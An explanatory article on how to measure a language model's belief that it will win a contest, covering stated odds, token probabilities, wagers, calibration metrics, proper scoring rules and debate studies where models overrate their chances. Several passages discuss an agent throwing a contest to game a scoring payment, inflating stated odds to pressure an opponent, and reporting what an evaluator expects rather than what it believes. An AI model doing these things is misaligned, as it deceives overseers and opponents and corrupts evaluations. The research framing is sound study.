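# Measuring a language model's win probability through stated odds, token probabilities and wagers

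## What a win probability is and four ways to read one from a model

A win probability is the chance, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives itself of winning a particular contest. A chess player has one before a game, and so does a company before a lawsuit. The number matters because the other side often offers a settlement, and the agent must decide whether to accept it or fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two rational sides would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. An agent that overrates its odds may turn such a settlement down.

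Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face this choice too, since people set them to debate, bargain and play games against one another. No part of a model is labeled "my odds of winning", so an observer has to get the number from something the model produces, and there are four ways to do this. The first is to ask the model for a number (its stated odds). The second is to ask it whether it will win and read the probability its output layer gives to the word "Yes" (a token probability). The third is to offer it a bet on itself and see how much it stakes (a wager). The fourth is to give it the real choice many times, with different sums at stake, and work out which probability would explain what it picks (a revealed belief).

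### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns each candidate for the next word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks a word, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

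The temperature setting divides the raw scores before the softmax. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. The model's raw scores and the order of the four words stay the same.

A model's output includes both the numbers it writes and the probabilities it gives to possible tokens. If a model writes "I have a 73% chance", it generated the "73" in the same way as the rest of the text. The probability it gave to writing "73" at that point might have been 0.2 or 0.9, and neither figure is its chance of winning.

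### How a contest differs from a factual question

Most research on the confidence of language models uses questions with a known answer. The model's answer is already right or wrong when it reports its confidence, and later actions can't change that.

In a contest, by contrast, the chance of winning depends on what both sides do. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which gives each contestant's chance of winning from everyone's effort. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses a common form, the Tullock contest, in which an agent's chance is its own effective effort divided by the total. In the simplest version, an agent that puts in 30 against an opponent's 20 wins 60% of the time. If the opponent also puts in 30, the agent's chance falls to 50%, even though its own effort hasn't changed.

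An agent's win probability also depends on its own effort, so the question "what are your odds?" is ambiguous unless it specifies an effort level. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. Against an opponent whose effort is 20, an effort of 20 wins half the time and nets 50 − 20 = 30 on average, while an effort of 30 wins 60% of the time and nets 60 − 30 = 30 on average. The two plans are worth the same, so a model that reports 50% and one that reports 60% may differ only in how much effort they plan to make.

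Finally, if a draw is impossible, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition for any number of contestants, and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives the two-player case, where one side's chance is one minus the other's. When draws are possible, the two chances add up to less than one. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a test of football forecasts by language models, the average forecast gave a draw a 24.7% chance, leaving about 75% for the two teams combined.

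When draws are impossible, the rule lets researchers check for overconfidence without knowing who won, which they can't do with a quiz. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates among ten models and had each debater privately rate its chance of winning, from 0 to 100, after every speech. (They called these ratings bets, but they are stated odds in the sense used here.) One side wins each debate, so the average rating should be 50. It was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides claimed more than 75%. Two debaters can both reasonably rate themselves above 50% in a single debate, since neither has seen everything the other has, but an average above 50 means that these models, which came out in 2024 and early 2025, overrated themselves.

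### One contest and four readings

The contest that follows is invented. The winner takes a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. Fighting costs 20, win or lose. Before the fight, the opponent offers the agent 40 to walk away. Write p for the agent's win probability. Fighting then brings 100p − 20 on average and walking away brings 40, so fighting pays more when

100p − 20 > 40, which means p > (40 + 20)/100 = 0.60.

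That 60% is the fight threshold, which is the sum of the offer and the cost of fighting, divided by the prize. This assumes the agent cares only about its average payoff. An agent that dislikes risk would want better odds than 60% before fighting.

Suppose the agent is a language model, and we take all four measures before it decides. Asked for its odds, the model writes 73%. Asked to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it will win, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.44 and "No" 0.36, with the rest on other tokens, so "Yes" has 0.44/0.80 = 55% of the combined probability of the two words. It will pay up to 65 for a ticket that pays 100 if it wins, which implies a win probability of 65%. It fights if the offer is below 42 and accepts if it is above 42, which fits a win probability of 62%, since 100 × 0.62 − 20 = 42.

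| Measure | Win probability | Average payoff from fighting | Better choice against an offer of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | 73% | 53 | fight |
| Token probability | 55% | 35 | accept |
| Wager | 65% | 45 | fight |
| Revealed belief | 62% | 42 | fight |

An observer who had only the token probability would expect the model to take the 40, but any of the other three measures would lead them to expect a fight. How much this difference matters depends on the offer. At an offer of 30, the threshold for fighting is a 50% chance of winning, and all four measures are above it. At 50, the threshold is 70%, and only the stated odds are above it.

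The revealed belief is calculated from the model's choices, which gives it an unfair advantage in fitting them. It is useful only if a number calculated from some choices predicts others that the observer hasn't seen. Even if it predicts them perfectly, it could be a terrible estimate of how often the model wins.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single contest can't show which of the four numbers is closest to the truth, because the model could win or lose whether its chance of winning was 55% or 73%. Judging a measure takes many contests and a way of scoring its estimates against the results.

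A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it wins, so it should win about 70% of the contests to which it gives a 70% chance. If it gives 70% to ten contests and wins five, it is overconfident by 20 points. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts cases into bins by probability, takes the gap between average probability and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. If the model also gives 40% to thirty other contests and wins twelve, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all forty contests is 10/40 × 0.20 = 0.05.

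A real case shows what a gap can cost. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model compared 490 pairs of responses and stated the probability that response A would beat response B. Where the stated figure lay between 0.6 and 0.8, it averaged 0.69, and A won 46% of the time. With the payoffs of the invented contest, someone who fought in all of those cases would net 46 − 20 = 26 on average and pass up 40. (The model was a referee there, with no side of its own to overrate.)

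Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. A model that wins half its contests and says 50% before each one has an ECE of zero, but its forecasts don't help in choosing which contests to fight. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point about any constant confidence equal to the overall success rate. A constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases that turn out true above those that turn out false.

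The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen won contest received a higher number than a randomly chosen lost one. Suppose a model gave 80% and 60% to two contests it won, and 70% and 40% to two it lost. Of the four possible pairs of a win and a loss, the win has the higher number in all but one, where the win got 60% and the loss got 70%, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, so a model that inflates every confidence by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

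The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 after a win and 0.49 after a loss, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, and five models scored worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing at 25% confidence would earn.

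ECE and the Brier score can disagree about which of two confidence measures is better. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, in small Qwen models answering factual and mathematical questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), because agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated figures looked calibrated because they clustered near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never rose above 0.50, so a rule that acts only above 60% would never have acted in those nine.

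### Good ranking on the wrong side of a threshold

A decision like fight-or-accept depends on whether the win probability is above a fixed threshold, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Suppose the model faces the invented contest four times and would win the first two fights and lose the last two. The table gives three sets of forecasts and the total payoff each would bring to an agent that fights whenever the forecast is above 60% and otherwise takes the 40.

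| Forecasts for the four contests (win, win, loss, loss) | AUROC | Brier score | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 80%, 75% | 1 | 0.304 | 120 |
| 70%, 65%, 55%, 50% | 1 | 0.191 | 240 |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.250 | 160 |

The forecasts in the top row rank the contests perfectly, but they lead the agent to fight all four, winning 80 twice and losing 20 twice. It would have done better with the constant 50% forecast, which doesn't distinguish between the contests but leads it to take the offer every time. Subtracting 25 points from each forecast in the top row leaves the ranking unchanged, and the agent then fights only the two contests it wins.

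Token probabilities are especially vulnerable to this. Reading the invented model's 55% at a temperature of 0.1 turns it into 88%, far over the threshold, although contests all read at that temperature keep their order. Changing the prompt can do more damage. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) fixed the answers that five open models had given and varied only the text before the answer when reading its token probability. The average rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the order of the answers changed too.

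### Agreement and prediction

The evidence on whether the four measures agree is mixed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision with set thresholds, error penalties or bets. They tested whether a single number per case could account for all the responses. For the most capable models it largely could, and one plainly stated probability carried over 90% of the predictive power. Weaker models often required better odds before acting when the prompt framed the same decision as a bet. Ghosh and colleagues found worse agreement in the small models they tested, which stated a confidence of 90 or more on most questions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two and a pass scores zero, a model should answer whenever it has more than a two-thirds chance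 of being right. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

When the measures disagree, the one that predicts the model's choice need not be the most accurate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let four models decline to answer quiz questions and compared two earlier measures of their confidence, one from token probabilities and one from the models' own ratings. The ratings were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they improved predictions of when the model would decline, beyond what the token probabilities predicted. Declining a quiz question is somewhat like accepting an offer, except that a quiz has no opponent who might also be overrating their chances.

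## What bets and scoring rules can reveal in theory

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in a 1926 essay that a bet can measure a belief, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did the same in *La prévision* (1937). Both treat a degree of belief as a betting rate, the price an agent thinks fair for a ticket divided by what the ticket pays. The wager and the revealed belief both rest on this idea, as does promising a model a score for accurate odds.

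### Probability as a price

Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, define a bet as fair for an agent if the agent would either buy or sell the ticket at the same price. The invented model whose wager implied a 65% chance of winning would expect to gain 5 by buying its ticket at 60 or selling it at 70, so its only fair price is 65. The definition requires both sides because an agent's willingness to buy at 60 shows only that its win probability is at least 60%.

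A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose prices break the rules of probability. Suppose a model will pay 73 for a ticket that returns 100 if it wins a contest, and 45 for a ticket that returns 100 if it loses. If draws are impossible, a bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects 118 and pays out 100 whoever wins. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. Two overconfident contestants can together lose money in the same way, even if each one's prices are consistent. A bookmaker who sold each side a ticket on its own victory at 72.9, the average opening rating in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, would collect 145.8 and pay out 100.

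De Finetti at first thought it obvious that betting reveals an agent's probability. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes his later doubts. People don't value money in proportion to its amount, and they may not care much about a small bet. The bookmaker also turns the measurement into a game. Suppose an agent believes it has a 60% chance of winning and expects the bookmaker to sell it, at whatever price it names, a ticket that pays 100 if it wins. It does better to name 50 than 60, since it then pays 50 for a ticket it thinks is worth 60. Ramsey had raised similar worries about money and about people's eagerness or reluctance to bet, and added that offering a bet may itself change someone's opinion.

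Contests also pose a problem because they may never take place. De Finetti held that probabilities apply only to events whose outcome someone can check. In a betting set-up, this is because nobody can lose money on a bet that is never settled. If a model accepts an offer instead of fighting, nobody finds out whether it would have won. The usual solution is to cancel the bet and refund the stake if the contest doesn't take place. A price agreed on those terms measures the chance of winning if the fight happens, which is the number needed to choose between fighting and accepting an offer.

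### The quadratic scoring rule

De Finetti's later method did not need a bookmaker. The agent reports a probability, and a formula known in advance, called a scoring rule, sets the payment based on that report and whether the event happens. A badly chosen scoring rule rewards lying. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose fee equals the probability she gave to whatever weather occurs. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, an honest forecast earns her 0.54 on average, while claiming to be certain of sun earns her 0.70.

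The quadratic rule, which pays 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast, removes this temptation. If r is the reported win probability and y is the result (1 or 0), the reward is 1 − (r − y)². An agent that believes it will win with probability p expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r².

The slope of this expression in r is 2p − 2r. It is positive when r is below p, negative when r is above p and zero at r = p, so the best report is the belief itself. The expression also equals 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². The report affects only the last term, so reporting r instead of p lowers the expected score by (r − p)².

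The table below is for an agent with p = 0.6. The last column gives the average reward under the rule from the weather example, where the reward equals the probability given to the actual result.

| Report | Quadratic reward after a win | After a loss | Average at p = 0.6 | Average under the weather forecaster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
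| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the quadratic rule, an honest report earns the best expected score, but only by a small margin. Overstating the probability by 10 percentage points lowers the expected score by 0.01, so an agent that finds the calculation tiresome, or gains something else from sounding confident, has little reason to report honestly. Scaling up the rewards widens the gap in absolute terms without changing the best report, since, as Neyman notes, multiplying a proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant keeps it proper.

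The quadratic rule is equivalent to a choice among bets. Reporting 60% gives a certain 0.64 plus a ticket that pays 0.20 on a win. Reporting 90% gives a certain 0.19 plus a ticket that pays 0.80 on a win. Reporting 50% involves no bet, and reporting anything lower is a bet on losing.

Every proper rule works this way, as the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1971. In Neyman's account of the proof, an honest agent's expected score, plotted against its belief, forms a curve that bends upward. For the quadratic rule the curve is 1 − p(1 − p). Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at that report and runs from the score after a loss at one end to the score after a win at the other. If an agent misreports, its line lies below the curve at its true belief, by (r − p)² for the quadratic rule. Any other upward-bending curve gives another proper rule. One of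 these is the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. At p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected score of −0.67 and a report of 90% has an expected score of −0.98. A contestant that claims certainty and loses scores minus infinity, so the rule suits cases where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

### What the size of a stake shows

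A simpler method is to give the model 100 points and let it stake as many as it likes on its own victory at even odds. A stake of s gains s points after a win and loses s after a loss, so with a win probability of p the average gain is s(2p − 1), which is proportional to s. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one that cares only about its average payoff, should therefore stake all 100 points if p is above 0.5 and nothing if p is below. An agent with a 51% chance expects to gain 2 points by staking everything, and one with a 99% chance expects to gain 98, but both make the same bet.

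A stake in between has to come from something besides the agent's win probability, usually its attitude to risk. The best-known account of such stakes is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It describes an agent that maximizes the average logarithm of its money, and this gives the fastest long-run growth for someone who keeps reinvesting the winnings. Suppose a ticket costs m and pays 1 on a win, and the agent spends a fraction f of its money on tickets. A win multiplies its money by 1 − f + f/m and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The agent chooses f to maximize

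p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the slope to zero gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m), so p = m + f(1 − m). At even odds (m = 0.5), an agent with p = 0.65 stakes 30% of its money, and an observer recovers 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the price rises to 0.6, the same agent stakes only 12.5%, and the observer again recovers 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.65.

The inversion works only if the agent really has logarithmic tastes. Consider a model that stakes 30 of its 100 points at even odds.

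| Assumption about the agent | Win probability that a stake of 30 implies |
|---|---|
| It uses the stake as a confidence scale | 30% |
| It is risk neutral | exactly 50% |
| It follows the Kelly rule | 65% |
| It stakes half of what the Kelly rule advises, as cautious gamblers do | 80% |

An observer can't tell from the stake alone which row applies. Varying the price helps, because a Kelly bettor's stakes at several prices should all imply the same p, while a model that stakes 30 at every price isn't following the Kelly rule. Low stakes are uninformative either way. If the model may bet only on itself, the Kelly stake is zero for every win probability at or below the price. The budget can also mislead, because a model that gets a fresh 100 points for every contest has no bankroll to protect, which largely removes the argument for the caution that logarithmic utility implies.

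The Kelly bet is closely related to the logarithmic scoring rule. If an agent with probability p bets the Kelly stake at market price m, a win multiplies its money by p/m and a loss by (1 − p)/(1 − m). The logarithm of its money therefore changes by the logarithmic score of p minus that of m. Neyman describes prediction markets that use the same subtraction, in which each trader reports a probability and receives its score minus the score of the previous trader's report.

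Other designs ask for a probability and a stake together. Neyman credits Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) with a type of mechanism that redistributes forecasters' stakes according to how well their forecasts did. The observer can then read each forecaster's belief from the reported probability instead of inferring it from the size of the stake.

### The matching method

Risk attitudes don't matter when the agent chooses between two chances of the same prize. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) developed the method to find the lowest price at which someone would sell an item, and Karni (2009), in *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities*, described a version for beliefs. The agent chooses between a prize if it wins the contest and a lottery that gives the same prize with known probability q. If it prefers the contest at q = 0.60 and the lottery at q = 0.65, its win probability p lies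 between those numbers. The agent switches at q = p because anyone who wants the prize prefers the better chance of getting it, however cautious they are with money.

An experimenter can get the switch point in one step. The agent reports r, and then the experimenter draws q at random between 0 and 1. If q is above r the agent gets the lottery, and otherwise it gets the prize only if it wins the contest. The agent's overall chance of the prize is

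pr + (1 − r²)/2,

and this is highest at r = p. An agent with p = 0.6 has a 68% chance if it reports 60% and a 63.5% chance if it reports 90%. The loss from misreporting is (r − p)²/2, exactly half the loss under the quadratic rule with a top reward of 1.

The method assumes that the agent trusts the lottery and values a 60% chance of winning it the same as a 60% chance of winning the contest. Someone who enjoys competing would keep choosing the contest even when the lottery offered somewhat better odds, and an observer would mistake the enjoyment for confidence.

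### From many yes-or-no choices to one number

The switch point also explains why a scoring rule works. Suppose an opponent offers a settlement t in a contest with a prize of 1 and no cost of fighting. An agent that fights and loses gives up t, and one that settles when it would have won gives up 1 − t, so fighting is better on average when its win probability p is above t. Now suppose the agent must respond to every possible offer from 0 to 1 by reporting a single probability r and fighting whenever r is above the offer. Its best report is then r = p. After a loss, its errors are the offers below r that it turned down, and it gives up the sum of t from 0 to r, which is r²/2. After a win, its errors are the offers above r that it would have taken, and it gives up the sum of 1 − t from r to 1, which is (1 − r)²/2. Doubling these gives r² and (1 − r)², the penalties of the quadratic rule.

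The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 the general result that a proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of such threshold decisions, where the rule determines the weights. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule weights threshold t by 1/[t(1 − t)], which puts most of the weight near 0 and 1. Neither weighting is ideal for a model that will face only offers between 50% and 70% of the prize, since both count mistakes at thresholds where it will never have to choose.

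A model's stated probability can be checked against its decisions without assuming much about either. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a table of past cases, each with a few yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked for a decision about a new case at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If the answers switch once, from acting at low thresholds to not acting at high ones, the switch point gives a revealed belief (to within the spacing of the thresholds). If they switch back and forth, no single probability explains them. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning switched once in every case. With reasoning turned off, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open model also run without reasoning, fell from 71% with no features to 45% with five, so over half of the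 five-feature cases gave no revealed belief to compare with the stated one.

### An agent that wants to win

The derivations so far assume a forecaster who cares how the event turns out only because it affects the reward. This is mostly true of weather forecasters but not of contestants, who also care about winning itself.

Risk aversion pulls reports toward 50%, even for forecasters with no stake in the outcome, because under the quadratic rule a report of 50% pays 0.75 whatever happens. For example, an agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its reward does best to report about 74% when it believes its chance is 80%, and a little over 57% when it believes its chance is 60%. An overconfident but cautious agent could therefore look well calibrated. The matching method removes this effect by paying in chances of a fixed prize.

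It doesn't cancel the effect of wanting to win. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, showed that an agent with a prior stake in an event can give distorted answers to scoring rules and lotteries alike. Suppose a contestant has savings of 50 and will receive a prize of 100 if it wins, and its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its money. One more unit is worth 1/150 to it after a win and 1/50 after a loss, three times as much. It believes it has a 60% chance of winning. The most it will pay for a small ticket that returns 1 on a win is

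(0.6/150) / (0.6/150 + 0.4/50) = 1/3.

The price is low only because the agent is reluctant to put more money on an outcome in which it will already be rich. An observer who took the price at face value would conclude that the agent gives itself a 33% chance of winning, far below the 60% threshold of the invented contest in the previous section. The matching method gives the same 33% if the side prize is small and is paid on top of the contest's own prize.

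One way around this problem is to let the agent either fight for the contest's prize of 100 or give up the fight for a lottery that pays the same 100 with chance q. The agent then has no second prize to weigh against the first. But both options must include the same cost of fighting. If the agent pays the cost of 20 only when it fights, a risk-neutral agent with a 62% chance of winning switches to the lottery at q = 0.42, just as the invented model switched at a cash offer of 42, and the observer must add 20 percentage points to recover the 62%.

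A contestant can also change the result, so a bet that pays when it loses gives it a reason to lose. The quadratic rule pays more for a loss than for a win whenever the report is below 50%. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the agent would win 60% of the time if it tried, and the experimenter pays K times the quadratic score. Ignoring any cost of fighting, trying to win and reporting 60% earns 60 + 0.76K on average, while reporting 0% and losing on purpose earns K. Once K is above 250, losing on purpose pays better, and the report of 0% is a perfect forecast that doesn't measure the agent's chances if it tried. The score payment therefore has to be small relative to the prize, which further weakens an already slight incentive to report accurately. The matching method avoids this problem if the agent doesn't learn before the contest that it has drawn the lottery, because with a report of r,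 winning the contest raises its chance of the side prize by r, so losing never helps.

With a language model, unlike with a person, an experimenter can start two copies from the same point, ask one for a price or a report, and let the other play the match. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used separate conversations for beliefs and decisions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* for a related reason, which is that experiments with people had found that asking about beliefs can change what they do next. Separating the copies also prevents the one that bets from throwing the match. But that copy has to forecast another copy's play, which may not be quite the same question as forecasting its own.

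People also don't respond to proper incentives as theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a rule that pays the quadratic score as a chance of a fixed prize, which ought to make risk aversion irrelevant. Participants who received information about the payoffs reported the truth less often than those who didn't, and their false reports leaned toward the middle of the scale. When people saw the rule's payoffs as a plain choice among bets, most didn't choose the theoretically best one. The almost flat top of the reward curve probably makes this worse, because a small move toward 50% barely lowers the expected reward. So even if a model responded to payoffs just as people do, adding a scoring rule to the prompt might produce worse answers than simply asking for a probability.

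### Payoffs that exist only in the prompt

Researchers pay people real money for accurate forecasts, but a language model told "you will receive 0.84 if you win" receives nothing, keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, and is usually never told the result. Researchers disagree about whether a promised payoff can still encourage accurate forecasts from a model, and this question applies to prizes as well as scores.

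One side holds that scoring rules give a language model no incentive. Yamin and colleagues argue that studies of people can assume participants prefer more money to less, and that proper scoring rules rely on this assumption to reward honest reports in practice. They consider it much harder to justify assuming particular preferences for a language model, and difficult to create a credible incentive in a simulation. They therefore test only whether a model's reports and choices could belong to some roughly rational agent, without assuming specific preferences. Assigning preferences in the prompt may not solve the problem, since another paper by Yamin's group, cited by Sun and colleagues, found that models tended to fall back on their own preferences when a user specified different ones. If training has given a model a habit of sounding confident, describing a quadratic scoring rule in the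 prompt may not overcome that habit, because the description itself brings no reward.

The other side holds that instructions suffice. A model trained to follow instructions may treat a payoff as part of the task description, as a student does in a textbook problem about a gambler. On this view, its choices only need to change correctly when the stated payoffs change. Sun and colleagues' results give this view some support. On their simplest problems, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning chose the better action at all nine thresholds, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning effort. These models received no payment, but their choices still followed the costs stated in the prompt. GPT-5.5 was less reliable with reasoning turned off, picking the better action between 87% and 90% of the time when the researchers gave it the probability and asked it only to choose.

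That evidence is about the losses attached to decisions, and it is weaker for scoring rules. In the same experiments, every request for a probability included the quadratic rule and a statement that an honest report earns the highest expected score. Without a version that left the rule out, the accuracy of the reports can't show that the rule contributed anything. The statement about honesty may have made the reports accurate, or the models may have answered the same if asked plainly. The model also wasn't trying to win for a side in any of these problems.

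Training can give a model something like a real incentive, because the reward changes the model itself. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the proper reward 1 − (r − p)², where r was the model's stated probability and p was the known true probability. On weather problems, the loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the true one fell by 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model chose its actions in a separate conversation, the loss from those actions fell by only 0.024, but it fell by 0.111 when the model could first see its stated probability. The reward improved the model's stated probabilities but barely improved the choices it made without seeing them, which is a problem for anyone using those probabilities to predict whether the model will fight.

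Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that gives feedback only on an agent's behavior can guarantee that the agent honestly reports its beliefs, even if the feedback is always right during training. An agent that predicts what the evaluator will mark as correct earns the same training reward as one that says what it believes, but their reports can differ later, in situations where the evaluator would be wrong. The problem is smaller for a win probability than for hidden facts. When a judge decides a debate, the verdict is the result, so an honest forecast is a prediction of the verdict. The problem returns when the recorded result can differ from the actual one, for example in a game whose score the agent expects the grader to misread.

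Doubts about whether a prompt can motivate a model also apply to its choices between fighting and settling, because the prize, the settlement offer and the cost of fighting usually reach the model through a prompt too. If a promised score doesn't motivate the model, the promised 100 for winning may not either, and those choices would then reveal no belief. Anyone who treats them as evidence of belief has already accepted that described payoffs can guide a model, at least when they are part of the task. Some experiments make the payoff matter within the task by giving the model a bankroll that carries over from one bet to the next.

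An experimenter can test whether a model responds to scoring rules by giving it a bad one. Suppose a model reports a 60% win probability when asked plainly, and is then offered a rule that pays the probability it gave to the actual result. An agent that believes 60% and maximizes this payoff should report 100%. If the model does so, prompted payoffs affect its reports, and its answer under the quadratic rule can be interpreted as its belief, as the theory prescribes. If it reports 60% under both rules, the payoff isn't producing the number. The 60% might still be honest, but the scoring rule gives no extra reason to believe it.

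## Asking a model for its odds

Asking is the easiest way to get a win probability from a model. An observer can ask any chatbot "What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that you will win?" without seeing its token probabilities or setting up a bet. But the answer changes with how the observer asks, sometimes by enough to cross a fight threshold.

### How to word the question

The wording of a confidence scale can distort the odds a model gives. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of groups of models that debate a question, the prompt had each model reason, choose an answer and then rate its confidence from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 100 ("completely certain"). That scale doesn't suit a contest, because a contestant with no idea who will win should answer 0 even though its win probability is 50%. If its ratings rose evenly from there, a 60 would mean an 80% chance of winning.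 Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, avoided the problem by defining 0 as an event that definitely won't happen, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as an event that definitely will. They included these definitions because some models in their early tests read the scale backward and gave higher numbers to less likely events.

The observer also has to decide when to ask. Odds stated before a contest are a forecast, which a model needs when it weighs a settlement or decides whether to take on a contract. Odds stated after the contest, but before the result is known, are a judgment of how well the model did. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which people and four chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks, including trivia questions and a game of identifying sketches. People who had overrated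 themselves typically lowered their estimates afterward, though not by enough. The chatbots, if anything, became more overconfident. On average, Gemini expected to identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated it had identified 14.40.

If the opponent can see a model's stated odds, stating them becomes part of the contest. A model might claim a 90% chance of winning to scare the other side into settling, or lower its figure after reading a high one from its opponent. Keeping the odds private removes that strategic motive, although the model may still be playing the part of a confident contestant.

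Finally, the model can give its number straight away or reason first. Because each token depends on the text before it, a number that follows reasons the model will win may be higher than one that follows a list of its weaknesses. Instructions in the prompt can also shift the number. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models that had been told to be confident debated questions about cause and effect, and neither ever stated a confidence below 60%. Their opening figures were still lower on harder questions.

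### What debaters claim about their chances

Prasad and Nguyen's debate experiment, introduced in the first section, gives the most direct evidence on the odds models state when they face an opponent. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini argued for or against six motions in opening, rebuttal and closing rounds, and wrote down their reasons for each rating, or "bet".

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. Of these three, one made no other change, one added a statement that the model's chance of winning was exactly 50%, and one made both sides' bets visible.

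| Condition | Average after the opening | Average after the closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, told the chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with public bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The averages rose by 7 to 11 points during the debates in every condition. This is stranger than the high starting point, because a debater that has seen only its own opening speech has some reason to be confident. By the end it has also read the opponent's best arguments, and anything that raises one side's odds should lower the other's.

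Models were about 9 points less confident of winning against a copy of themselves than against a different model. Their confidence against a copy still averaged 64.1%, although a model has no reason to expect to be a better debater than its copy. Adding a sentence that put the chance of winning at exactly 50% brought the opening average to 50.0%, but it rose to 57.1% by the end of the debate, even though only one side could win. Either the sentence had stopped affecting the estimates, or the models on both sides rated their own arguments as stronger.

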